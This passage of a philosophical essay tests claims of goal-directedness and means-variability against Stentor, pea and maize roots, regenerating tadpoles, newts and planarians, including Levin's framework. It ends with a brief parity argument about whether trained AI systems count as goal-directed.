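Whether *Stentor* passes James's test depends on why it moves from one response to the next. Dexter and colleagues say the cell "changes its mind" about what to do. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda cites their experiment as a case of purposive behaviour. By Fulda's standard, a purposive system would have used a different means if its goal had required one. The typical order of *Stentor*'s responses does not show that it meets this standard, because a reflex with several steps could produce the same order.

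Suppose that irritation builds up in the cell with each pulse and fades between pulses. The cell bends when the irritation passes a low threshold, contracts at a higher one and detaches at the highest. If bending takes the cell out of the stream, the irritation fades; otherwise it rises to the next threshold. An observer would see the cell try one remedy after another, although no part of it registers whether a remedy has worked. The sodium azide in the 2019 experiment might have built up in the same way. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, to its length or to the accumulating poison.

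Their data on contraction and detachment bear on this explanation. If a cell leaves with probability p after each contraction, regardless of how many contractions came before, then the share of cells still attached after k contractions is

(1 − p)^k

This curve fitted the data well with p = 0.50, so Dexter and colleagues compare the decision to a fair coin toss. Each toss is independent of earlier ones, so if the comparison is right, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to leave than one that has contracted once. This counts against the idea that irritation builds up, at least for this last step, because rising irritation should make the cell more likely to leave. It counts equally against the idea that the cell keeps track of how often contraction has failed.

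Detachment after a contraction is probably less likely than a fair coin would suggest. The curve covers only the 44 cells that eventually detached and leaves out those that contracted and stayed. The complete list of sequences that Dexter and colleagues published contains about 170 contractions, and detachment followed only about a quarter of them. One cell contracted thirteen times without detaching, which would happen about once in 8,000 tries with a fair coin. The claim that earlier contractions don't affect the choice holds up better. About 36 percent of the cells that contracted detached after their first contraction, and 27 percent of those that contracted a second time detached after that one. The numbers are small and the recordings ended at different points, but there is no sign that repeated failure makes a cell more likely to change its response.

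A paired experiment could settle whether the failure of bending makes Stentor contract sooner. The experimenter would turn off the stream whenever one cell bent, and give a second cell exactly the same pulses whatever it did. Both cells would receive the same irritation, but only the first could stop it by bending. If the second cell contracted sooner, the difference would have to come from the failure of bending.

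Even without that result, *Stentor* meets the definition of means-variability. Bending, changing the beat of its cilia, contracting and swimming away are different kinds of movement, and each can take the cell out of reach of the irritant when a milder one has not. But some heating systems meet the definition too. If the main heater fails, a second thermostat is enough to switch on a back-up heater when the temperature falls two degrees below the set point. The test therefore shows less than James thought, at least when a system has a short, fixed list of means. Romeo can use a ladder he has never seen before, whereas *Stentor* has four responses, and natural selection could have fixed both the list and the usual order. Dexter and colleagues suggest a likely benefit of that order, which is that a cell in a rich hunting ground tries milder responses before giving up its place.

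Learning might make the list of responses less fixed, and there is some evidence that *Stentor* learns. *S. coeruleus* contracts when someone taps its dish but stops responding after many taps, a simple form of learning called habituation. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein synthesis speed up habituation, contrary to their effect in animals. Refractor has also reported that a team including the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman found associative learning in the same species, meaning that the cells learned to connect two stimuli. Both kinds of learning change when the cell responds without giving it a new response. The evidence for both also comes from the species that misled biologists in 1967, so it would be rash to assume that *S. roeseli* learns in the same ways.

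### How roots find richer soil

A plant can't leave a poor spot, but it can grow more roots in a better one. Side roots grow longer where a root meets nitrate, a common form of nitrogen in soil. The response also depends on the state of the whole plant. In *Arabidopsis*, a small cress and standard laboratory plant, roots short of nitrogen release small proteins that travel up to the shoot. The shoot then sends other signals down, and the roots that still have nitrate around them take up more of it.

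Biologists separate the two kinds of control by dividing one plant's roots between two containers. If all control were local, the roots in one container would grow the same way whatever the other container held. These split-root experiments can be hard to compare because their methods vary. *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case* reports that even experiments on nitrate in *Arabidopsis* differ in nitrate levels, light, sugar and growing time, and in which roots researchers measure.

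*Exodermis and Endodermis Respond to Nutrient Deficiency in Nutrient-Specific and Localized Manner* describes a split-root experiment on maize in which half of each plant's roots received no nitrogen. The roots branched more on the side that received nitrogen. After ten days the shoots weighed about as much as those of fully fed plants, while plants without nitrogen on either side were clearly smaller. This looks like Nagel's example of the blood, in which one organ makes up for a change in another. However, half a root system may be enough for a young maize plant, in which case there was little to make up for. When half the roots lacked iron instead, the shoots reached a normal weight, but half of each leaf blade turned pale because the plant moved too little iron across the leaf.

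Peas also respond to how the nutrient supply changes over time. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an experiment on 360 pea plants, each with one root in each of two pots. The supply in a pot was steadily low, average or high, or it rose or fell between the low and high levels, and the experiment covered all fifteen pairings of these five regimes. The plants grew more roots where the supply was rising, and did not respond to its present level alone. *E. coli* also responds to change over time, but over seconds, and a short chain of reactions is enough to explain its response.

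### Peas and unpredictable soil

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, asked whether peas also respond to variability itself. They based their prediction on risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed mainly for animals. For example, a bird might need ten seeds to survive the night. If one patch always yields eight seeds and another yields either none or sixteen, the bird should choose the variable patch, because eight seeds are not enough. If the constant patch always yields twelve and the variable one yields either none or twenty-four, the bird should choose the constant patch.

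The peas again had their roots in two pots. Both pots supplied the same average amount of nutrients, but the level stayed constant in one and varied in the other. After three months, The Scientist reported, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot. The plants behaved as the theory predicts for the bird. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), they grew more roots in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

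In *Decision-Making*, a commentary on the experiment, Schmid (2016) described this as a rational decision of a kind that researchers rarely observe in animals. Dener and colleagues were more careful, noting that nitrogen affects growth non-linearly, both in the single root and in the whole plant, and that this might explain some of the results even if peas have no evolved mechanism for dealing with variability.

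A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a root's growth depends only on the nutrient level n around it, in arbitrary units, and follows an S-shaped curve:

growth = n²/(1 + n²)

Growth rises faster and faster with n at first, then levels off. In poor soil, a constant level of 0.3 gives growth of 0.08. A level that alternates between 0 and 0.6 has the same average but gives 0.13, because the good periods more than make up for the bad ones. In rich soil, a constant level of 2 gives 0.80, while alternating between 0 and 4 gives only 0.47, because the extra nutrients in the good periods add little. The imaginary plant would therefore grow more roots in the variable pot when soil is poor and in the constant pot when it is rich, although it has no way to measure variability and its two roots exchange no signals.

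The calculation means that the reversal of preference is weak evidence for a decision, although real pea roots do not follow this exact curve and the calculation doesn't prove that the peas in the experiment worked this way. Oxford University quotes Kacelnik as saying that the team did not yet know how the plants sense variance or whether their physiology is specially adapted to respond to risk, and that they did not conclude that plants are intelligent in the sense used for animals.

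### The fan, the lamp and the failed replication

Researchers have argued much more about whether peas can learn. For *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues grew pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze, where each shoot had to grow into one arm or the other. For three days before the shoot reached the fork, a fan blew on the seedling and then a light came on. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others it was always in the opposite arm. Peas grow toward light, but without training the fan did not affect which way they grew. After training, Gagliano and colleagues reported, the position of the fan alone influenced which way they grew. If so, the peas had learned that the fan was a sign of light, much as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell was a sign of food.

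In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the procedure with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) objected in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's set-up was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020) compared the two set-ups in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* and argued that the differences could not explain the failure to replicate the effect.

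Lawrence, who works at the Minimal Intelligence Laboratory in Murcia, Spain, writes in the essay *What Counts As A Mind?* that nobody has replicated the result since. This carries weight because the laboratory is sympathetic to the idea of plant learning. It now plans to try again with methods better suited to plants, and to test whether peas can connect two stimuli separated in time. Yet some botanists already treat the matter as settled. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a recent review, presents the original experiment as a demonstration. One positive result and one larger negative one do not justify that, and at present there is no good reason to credit peas with associative learning.

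A successful replication would matter a great deal for theories of learning, and some philosophers make learning a condition of agency. It would matter less for whether plants can change their means to a goal. A trained pea would respond to a new sign of light, but it would still reach the light by bending its shoot as it grows, as every pea does, whereas Macfarlane's rats could switch from swimming to wading.

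### Tendrils that open before they touch

Climbing plants come closer to what most people would call a choice. A young pea or bean sweeps its growing tip in wide loops until it comes near something it can climb. Lawrence describes beans that use several senses to find a support and then lunge at it. Researchers who filmed pea tendrils in three dimensions found that the tendrils open differently for thick and thin supports before touching them. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes such an "approach-to-grasp" movement as purposeful planning.

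The tendril adjusts before contact, so the plant must be sensing the support from a distance. But if some signal from the support is stronger when the support is thick, the tendril could open to a matching degree without any plan, as a pupil narrows in proportion to the light. The pea is adjusting a single activity, like a falcon that alters its flight to match its prey. A pea that lost its tendrils and began to climb by winding its stem around the pole, as a bean does, would be switching to a different means.

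### Choosing where to grow and choosing how to feed

The philosophers Paco Calvo, who runs the laboratory in Murcia, and Miguel Segundo-Ortin are among the main defenders of plant cognition. Nautilus reports that Calvo thinks plants have memories and can learn from the past and anticipate the future. Lawrence similarly argues that plants make decisions by combining information from all over their bodies, and that it is important for a plant to get these decisions right because it can't quickly undo growth in the wrong direction.

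The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues reject such claims. *Debunking a myth*, which Taiz co-wrote, cites a review of experiments on associative learning in plants, most from the 1960s. The experiments' results were mixed, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones.

According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a recent review of the debate, the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to interpret it. In one of its examples, damage to an *Arabidopsis* leaf sends a wave of calcium to distant parts of the plant, where it sets off defences. Hardly anyone disputes that this wound signal occurs, but some biologists call it information processing in a cognitive sense and others call it sophisticated physiology. The review's account of the debate fits wound signals and root foraging but not the pea maze, where the disagreement is about whether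 the effect exists.

Both sides are partly right about whether plants choose among means. Those who say that plants only grow in response to local conditions are wrong about roots, since signals from the whole plant affect what each root does. Defenders of plant cognition are right that a plant with its roots in two pots divides its growth between them as one organism. But this is a decision about where to grow, and growing roots in one pot is the same kind of means as growing them in the other. A defender might answer that for an organism that moves by growing, choosing a direction is choosing a means. But then a torpedo that turns left when it could have turned right has also chosen among means, and the test requires nothing more than steering.

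Some of the dispute is about whether plants are cognitive. Lee's *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?* discusses the objection that they are not, because they do not compute with inner representations. Resolving this would not settle whether plants vary their means, just as we can tell that the back-up heater takes over from the main one without knowing whether it represents anything.

Ordinary plant physiology provides a better case than any of the famous experiments. Peas can take up nitrogen from the soil, but they can also get it from bacteria housed in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar in return. Plenty of nitrate in the soil suppresses the nodules, and when nitrate is scarce the pea forms more of them, if the right bacteria are present. Housing bacteria and growing into richer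 soil are different kinds of activity that supply the same nutrient. The pea shifts between them gradually and can use both at once, just as the human body does when it removes water through the kidneys and sweat glands. Anyone who counts the human case as means-variability should count the pea's as well.

### The four tests applied to the cell and the plants

After a contraction, *Stentor* slowly extends to its normal size and resumes feeding, which is a clear if modest case of persistence. The evidence for plasticity is weaker. Jennings's cells avoided carmine and those in the later experiments avoided beads in sodium azide, so the response does not depend on one irritant. But Dexter and colleagues did not vary the starting conditions systematically, and they recorded the cells' responses without measuring how much each one reduced exposure to the beads.

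*Stentor* does better on means-variability than the bacterium, but it has few means, and nobody has shown that the failure of one response triggers the next. There is little sign that its target can be reset. Habituation in *S. coeruleus* changes the cell's threshold for contracting rather than its target. The cell comes to tolerate taps that used to make it contract, but it still returns to the same extended, feeding state.

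Plants do best on plasticity. They shift root growth in ways that tend to bring in more nutrients, across many combinations of rich, poor, rising and falling supplies. They also show a slow kind of persistence, since a plant that has lost part of its roots usually grows new ones until root and shoot are roughly in balance again. Plants pass the test of means-variability because of their root nodules, not because of their behavior in mazes or paired pots.

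The balance between root and shoot is also the closest thing these plants have to a resettable target. A plant short of nitrogen grows more root for each gram of shoot, and a shaded plant grows less, so the proportion it restores after damage depends on its surroundings. The surroundings could be said to reset the target, but the plant could equally be said to have a single target, an even supply of light and nutrients, which it achieves with different proportions in different places. To decide between these descriptions, an experimenter would have to change the proportion the plant restores without changing its surroundings.

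## Reaching one end state by new routes: regenerating tissues

A plant that loses some of its roots grows new ones that aren't copies of the old, but some animals replace the same parts they lost. A salamander regrows whatever part of a limb is missing, whether a hand or a whole arm, and growth stops when the limb is about the right size. Planarians, small freshwater flatworms, can regrow a whole body from a fragment. James set bodily development aside, but the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin thinks regeneration passes James's test.

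### How a limb or a worm regrows the right parts

After an amputation, skin grows over a salamander's stump, and cells beneath it gather into a mound called a blastema, which grows into the missing part. Cells along the limb carry chemical marks of their position, and a blastema normally produces only the parts beyond the cut. A blastema at the wrist therefore makes a hand, while one in the upper arm makes an elbow, a forearm and a hand.

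To regenerate, a planarian relies on neoblasts, stem cells that can turn into any other kind of cell. A fragment cut from the middle of a worm grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its rear one. This depends on a circuit of genes that gives the two ends different positional information, as Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity*. The protein β-catenin promotes tail growth, and if experimenters suppress it, a head grows at the rear as well. An untreated fragment also remodels its old tissue and becomes a small worm with ordinary proportions.

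Calling the finished anatomy a set point means that a departure from it starts growth or remodelling, which stops once the tissue has returned to it. This much can be observed in a salamander. Levin goes further in a conversation with McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock (*Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, Thoughtforms Life Podcast). He describes a loop that measures the present state, compares it with a stored one and makes corrections in proportion to the difference, roughly as a thermostat does. But a stretched elastic solid recovers its shape without comparing it with anything, so the return of the anatomy doesn't by itself show that the tissue stores a description of it.

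### Tadpoles with misplaced eyes and jaws

Tufts University's *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012) describes how Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin deformed the faces of frog tadpoles by injecting messenger RNA into one cell of each two-cell embryo, so that one side of the head developed abnormally. They photographed the tadpoles at set intervals and measured the positions of 32 landmarks on the top and underside of the head. Between days 9 and 23, one tadpole had a deformed jaw on its right side, an almost flat gill arch, and a misshapen right eye that was out of place. By days 131 to 170, the jaw had its usual U shape, the arch had curved, and the eye had become rounder and moved into line with the left one.

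Facial organs move only slightly in normal growth, but in the badly deformed tadpoles they moved much farther. Jaws and gill arches recovered best, and eyes and noses less reliably. The faces looked normal long before the tadpoles turned into frogs. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that each organ gauges its distance and angle from a stable reference point, perhaps the brain, by exchanging signals with it, but they had not identified the signals.

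In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) deformed tadpoles in four other ways and counted how many recovered. After treatment with the drug thioridazine, more than 60 percent had severely malformed cartilage at the first stage measured, but only 13 percent did a few stages later. With a treatment that hinders cartilage formation, the share with any malformation fell from about 80 to 43 percent. That share never exceeded 10 percent among untreated tadpoles. Staining the cartilage requires killing the tadpole, so these percentages compare different animals, and deaths among the worst affected could have lowered the later figures. But Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles, and most of those with abnormal eyes after thioridazine came to match the untreated ones.

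Other defects did not improve. Throughout the experiment, 90 to 98 percent of tadpoles treated with the drug ICI 118,551 had severely malformed or missing cartilage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make missing pieces anew. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a limit on repair that missing parts do not explain. Tadpoles treated with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms, had jaws that were too narrow and became narrower as the tadpoles grew, and their eyes began with normal proportions but became abnormal. If these tissues store a description of the right face, ivermectin must have damaged either the description or the machinery that uses it.

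Levin's *Bioelectric networks* (2023) emphasises that the displaced organs take novel paths to form a normal face. This isn't a case of means-variability, since a torpedo launched from another side also takes a new path. An eye that starts in the wrong place has to travel further or in another direction, but as far as anyone has shown, it gets there by ordinary growth and remodelling of tissue. The tadpoles show persistence and plasticity, but only for some kinds of damage.

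### A kidney tube made by one cell

The kidney tubules of newts are a better candidate. In the 1940s the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Extra sets make the cells larger, but the newts were about the usual size because they had fewer cells. Their kidney tubules also kept their usual width. Ordinarily eight to ten cells surround the tubule's channel. In newts with larger cells, fewer cells surrounded it, and when the cells were largest, a single cell bent round to form the tube by itself.

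*Bioelectric networks* treats this as a change of mechanism. In an ordinary tubule, neighbouring cells co-operate to form the wall. In the extreme case, a single cell's cytoskeleton (its internal scaffolding) wraps the cell around itself. If that is right, the newt reaches a fixed end by a different kind of means.

However, the difference may be only one of degree. If n cells form a ring, each has to bend through 360/n degrees, which is 45 degrees for eight cells, 90 for four and 360 for one. Cells in an ordinary tubule are already slightly wedge-shaped, partly because of the cytoskeleton. If each cell bends until it fits around a channel of a certain width, a large cell will bend further than a small one, and a very large one will go all the way round. The newt would then be using one means to a greater extent, as a torpedo does when it turns its rudder further. To rule this out, someone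 would have to show that the giant cells use machinery that ordinary tubule cells do not.

No individual newt switches methods, either. A newt with giant cells has had them since it was an embryo, so the one-celled tube doesn't replace a tube that failed.

### Planarians that regrow two heads

The end state stayed the same in the tadpoles and newts, but experiments on planarians test whether it can change. Every living cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells exchange ions through channels called gap junctions, so a pattern of voltages extends over the whole worm. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off planarians and briefly treated the middle fragments with a drug that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter grew a head at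 each end, as The Scientist reported, and the others grew into ordinary-looking worms.

*Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes an earlier experiment in which biologists cut two-headed worms again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues, and the fragments still grew two heads. This alone is weak evidence for a stored target, because a two-headed worm has head tissue at both ends and a fragment from its middle may just continue that arrangement.

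The ordinary-looking worms are more informative, because when Durant and colleagues cut them again, without any drug, about the same proportion of the fragments grew two heads. The treatment had changed these worms too, although the change didn't show until the next injury. Their DNA was unaltered, and their tissues looked normal under the microscope, as did the distribution of their neoblasts and the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail. But the pattern of voltages along the body had changed, and when the team reversed that change, later fragments grew one head again. Fallon Durant, quoted in *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), called the voltages "a kind of pattern memory".

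This comes close to the definition of a resettable target, because the end state changed while the machinery of regeneration stayed the same, as far as Durant and colleagues could measure. It also meets a test that Levin proposes in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He says a system has a goal if the efficient way to change what it does is to alter the goal and let the system carry on unaided, without rewiring its parts. Levin adds that the hidden pattern is a simple representation of something that isn't yet the case, since it reflects how many heads the worm will grow after an injury, not how many it has now.

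But the voltage pattern differs from a thermostat's dial in two ways. First, it set the odds of two outcomes rather than fixing one, as a dial set to 23 °C does. Levin says that the altered worms have a memory of two heads and make two heads when cut, but only about a quarter of the fragments in the experiment did. Second, a dial has many settings, while these experiments moved worms only between one head and two. *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, a Tufts thesis, accordingly describes the anatomical targets as "multistable", meaning the system can settle into any of several separate states.

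Head shape is harder to change permanently than the number of heads. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that after brief treatment with a gap-junction blocker, decapitated worms of another species regrew heads like those of several related species, with brains altered to match. Within several weeks, these heads changed back to the usual shape, so the drug had moved the worms away from their target shape without changing the target.

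### Levin's framework and its debt to James

These experiments are central to the framework that Levin (2022) set out in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, or TAME. It places systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to the easiest way to change what they do. Changing a mechanical clock's behaviour requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, and the person who turns the dial needn't know how the heater works. Animals respond to training, and people respond to reasons as well. Levin thinks only experiments can show where a system belongs on this axis. Attributing hopes to a thermostat doesn't improve predictions of what it will do, but biologists who treat a tissue like a clock may have to manage every detail of it.

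TAME defines intelligence as skill in moving through a space toward desirable regions without getting stuck. The space may be the ground an animal walks on or the set of anatomies a tissue could have. Levin sees no sharp line between knowing something and "knowing" it in quotation marks, but he adds that his hypotheses about voltage patterns don't depend on this view.

In *Darwin's agential materials* (2023) and elsewhere, Levin adopts James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. His TAME framework replaces the idea of the end in James's account with a set point.

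Levin and Resnik (2026), in the second part of *Mind Everywhere*, loosen the standard further. They begin with James's definition, but then say that the lowest forms of intelligence need only persistence and plasticity. They therefore count a thermostat as slightly intelligent, and by that standard James's iron filings would seem to qualify too. They treat having several means, which the filings lack, as just one of more than twenty characteristics that can make a system more intelligent. They intend the list for general use, and would apply it to ant colonies, economies and artificially intelligent machines.

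### The case for mental terms

Levin and David Resnik, who works on ethics at the US National Institutes of Health, argue that hypotheses about memory and goals led to these experiments, whereas chemical explanations of the results came after the discoveries. They do not claim that regeneration breaks any law of chemistry. They also point out how little the experimenters had to do. In one case, a treatment during the first 24 hours led to the regrowth of a leg over a year and a half, without anyone directing the individual steps. Levin and Resnik conclude that biologists do best to treat such a tissue as an agent that stores and uses information about a goal. Describing it only in molecular terms, they argue, would be like denying that computers run algorithms because the laws of electricity cover everything inside them.

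Levin and Resnik answer five objections. The first is that biology already has good theories of goal-directedness. They reply that these theories can stay, and that natural selection or simple feedback may be enough to explain many cases. The second is that talk of minds conflicts with materialism, but they assume no minds beyond physical things. The third is that tissues merely follow the rules of chemistry. They reply that brains do too, and people still find it useful to describe what brains do in psychological terms. The fourth is that they mistake complexity for intelligence. They reply that observation alone never justifies calling a system intelligent, because someone has to disturb the system and find out what it can do. The fifth is that it is odd to expect cognition where there is no brain. They reply that ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters all evolved before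 brains did.

The replies about materialism and chemistry are sound, but they show only that chemistry doesn't rule out intelligence. The positive case depends on how useful mental terms are, and false ideas can be useful. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid. Small interventions can also have large, well-organised effects where nobody suspects a mind. Geneticists have produced an eye on a fruit fly's leg by switching on one gene there, without needing to think of the leg as an agent.

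Levin and Resnik could say they mean only that talk of goals is useful. They write that the detection of agency depends on the observer, and that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give good prediction and control. A sceptic could accept that, because saying that a worm has a goal would then mean only that such tools work on worms. But the usefulness of these tools doesn't support Levin's claim in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that groups of cells solving anatomical problems are "a kind of mind". McShea, who mostly agrees with Levin about the biology, objects to such language on the podcast because he thinks most people will take it to mean that something non-physical acts on matter. He prefers to talk of fields, large physical structures that direct what happens inside them.

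### How much searching a worm avoids

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to get past the dispute over words by measuring intelligence. They treat an organism as searching a space of possible states for one that solves its problem, and define its search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy an organism needs to reach a solution, and τ_blind is the average a random walk needs with the same possible moves and obstacles. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold increase in efficiency. An amoeba crawling toward a chemical source has a K of about 2.

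The planarian in the other example scores about 21. Barium chloride disrupts the flow of potassium in a planarian's cells, and about 83 percent of worms placed in it lose their heads within three days. If they stay in the solution, new tissue appears after about 15 days, and by day 37 they have complete heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts, or 2 percent of the total, are expressed at different levels in these heads than in ordinary ones.

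To estimate the cost of a blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a joint change in ten of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. A headless worm has roughly 100,000 neoblasts, and each divides about every 30 hours. If every neoblast tried one new combination per division, it would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

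K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption that ten genes had to change. With everything else the same, K would be about 9 if five genes had to change, 3 if three did, and 0.1, hardly better than chance, if two did. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline conservative, and in one respect it is, because the blind search considers only genes that did change. But they also assume that only one combination works, and K would fall by six if a million did.

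The calculation also counts a partly correct answer as a failure. If each of the ten changes helped a cell a little by itself, cells could find all ten by trying one gene at a time. That would take a few thousand trials, which 100,000 neoblasts could complete in a single round of division. This simple trial and error would score at least as high as the worm against the original baseline.

Proteins raise a similar problem. A chain of 100 links, each with three positions, has 3¹⁰⁰ or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, yet many proteins of about this length fold within a second. Their K would be about 35, far above the worm's. Biochemists call this Levinthal's paradox and explain it by forces within the chain that pull it toward its folded shape. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that a fair random walk must face the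 same constraints as the system it is compared with. Once the walk is subject to those forces, the protein has little or no advantage over it. But a fair random walk for the worm would then have to include how its genes already regulate one another, which their calculation leaves out.

The experiment is better evidence than the score. Barium stopped one way of keeping a head's cells alive, and the worms grew new heads whose cells survived with a different set of ion channels. One TRPM channel appeared only in the new heads, and inhibiting TRPM channels removed the tolerance to barium. The worms also lost the tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and barium then destroyed their heads within a day. Planarians have probably had little contact with barium in nature, so they are unlikely to have evolved a response to barium in particular, although they may have evolved one to disturbed ion levels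 in general.

### Local rules with a stable result

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that any tissue stores a target. Perhaps each cell responds only to its surroundings, and normal anatomy is the stable result. Levin compares this idea to the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules about their neighbours. The rules produce intricate moving shapes, but it is very hard to work out which changes to them would produce a particular shape. Levin thinks living tissue is more like a system with a set point, which is easier to redirect. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) he contrasts a bowling ball with a mouse on a bumpy landscape. An observer can predict the ball's path from the bumps alone, but predicting the mouse's path also requires knowing how the mouse sees the landscape.

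But local rules can involve feedback, and they can have more than one stable result. Suppose that a quantity x changes according to

dx/dt = x − x³

From any positive starting value x settles at 1, and from any negative one it settles at −1. Here 1 stands for a one-headed worm and −1 for a two-headed one. The effect of a small push wears off, but a push past zero moves the system into the other state, where it remains until an equally strong push brings it back. If the drug leaves a worm close to zero and each cut adds a random disturbance, some fragments will grow into one-headed worms and others into two-headed ones. The equation thus imitates the main results with planarians, although nothing in it compares the present state with a stored one. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* includes a much more detailed simulation of interacting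 cells, which reproduces the altered head shapes.

An experiment on the legs of young cockroaches can distinguish between the two readings, because they predict opposite changes. Biologists cut one leg near the far end of a long segment and another near the beginning of the same segment, then joined the two long pieces, making the segment almost twice its normal length. If the leg tended to restore its overall shape, the segment should have become shorter or at least stopped growing. If cells only fill in whatever normally lies between them and their neighbours, it should have grown, because the join brought together cells from opposite ends of the segment. The segment grew, with the new tissue's bristles pointing backward, and the leg ended up even further from normal. Similarly, a salamander blastema moved from the upper arm to a stump at the wrist tends to grow another upper arm, forearm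 and hand.

These results favour local rules for limbs, but they don't settle the question for planarians. A comparable test would be to give a worm a voltage pattern unlike that of either a one-headed or a two-headed worm, remove the drugs and cut the worm several times. If the pattern is a stored target, the new one should last, and fragments should keep growing the anatomy that goes with it. If the worm has only a few stable states, the pattern should drift back to one of them. In that case, the planarian would still be goal-directed by a liberal criterion, since it would return to its end state from many conditions, but there would no longer be grounds for saying that it represents that state.

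### The cell or the tissue

If growing one head is a goal, it must belong to something larger than a cell, because no cell has a head. Levin and Resnik hold that a group of cells can have goals and memories that none of its members has. They think gap junctions help make this possible by letting linked cells share their electrical and chemical states. They also rank agents by the size of their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the goals an agent can pursue. A single cell regulates little beyond its own chemistry, but cells that build a limb together regulate something much larger over a longer time.

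A whole can have a goal that its parts lack. A thermostat's circuit keeps a room at 20 °C, though neither its sensor nor its heater does so alone. McShea makes a similar point about memory in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, arguing that no single brain cell could contain his memory of a childhood cat. Levin isn't certain of this, because small pieces of tissue moved from one animal to another sometimes change the host's whole pattern. They agree more closely about cells that lose contact with the body. According to Levin, a cancer cell cut off from its neighbours behaves like an amoeba for which the rest of the body is just its surroundings. It still maintains itself but no longer helps to maintain an organ.

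The cockroach leg's growth restored a smooth sequence of neighbouring cells, and a normal leg is the usual result. Similarly, *E. coli*'s feedback restores kinase activity, and the bacterium climbs gradients as a consequence. For limbs, then, the end that the feedback tracks seems to belong to small patches of tissue rather than the whole organ. The number of heads on a planarian is more plausibly a goal of the whole worm, because the voltage pattern that affects it runs the length of the body.

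### How regenerating tissues do on the tests

Planarians are about as persistent as any organism could be, since they recover even from losing their heads. Tadpoles are less persistent, because whether a face recovers depends on what deformed it. Both show strong plasticity, since planarian fragments from different parts of the body become whole worms and tadpole faces improve after several different treatments. The newt's tubules keep their width across a large range of cell sizes.

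Planarians in barium also pass the means-variability test, more convincingly than the newt's one-celled tubule or *Stentor*. They changed their ion channels after barium meant their old arrangement no longer worked, and they lost their barium tolerance in fresh water, where they didn't need it.

The two-headed planarians are the best case so far of a target that can be reset without a brain controlling the process, although the target has few known settings and chance affects the result. They are a stronger case than the bacterium's adjustable kinase activity because resetting a planarian's voltages changes what its tissues build. Most of this evidence comes from Levin's laboratory, so an independent replication with the ordinary-looking worms would be especially valuable.

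## The same criteria applied to trained AI systems

The criteria that bacteria, plants and flatworms meet concern how a system behaves when something disturbs it or blocks its way, or at most whether feedback guides it. They don't require cells, metabolism or evolution. Some AI systems also recover after disturbances and reach the same end from many starting points, so anyone who counts bacteria as goal-directed for these reasons seems bound to count those systems too.

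### The parity argument

According to this argument, a system is goal-directed if it tends to return to an end after disturbances and to reach it under varied conditions. Bacteria are called goal-directed because they do this. Some trained AI systems do it at least as well, so by the same criterion they are goal-directed too.

Critics can reject the conclusion that some AI systems have goals by adding a condition that bacteria meet and AI systems don't, or by denying that AI systems really show the behaviour. Someone who is sure that no computer program has goals can also decide that the criterion is too loose, and stop counting bacteria as goal-directed too. The conclusion doesn't settle whether those systems have minds, and it leaves out many trained systems, such as a network that only labels photographs.

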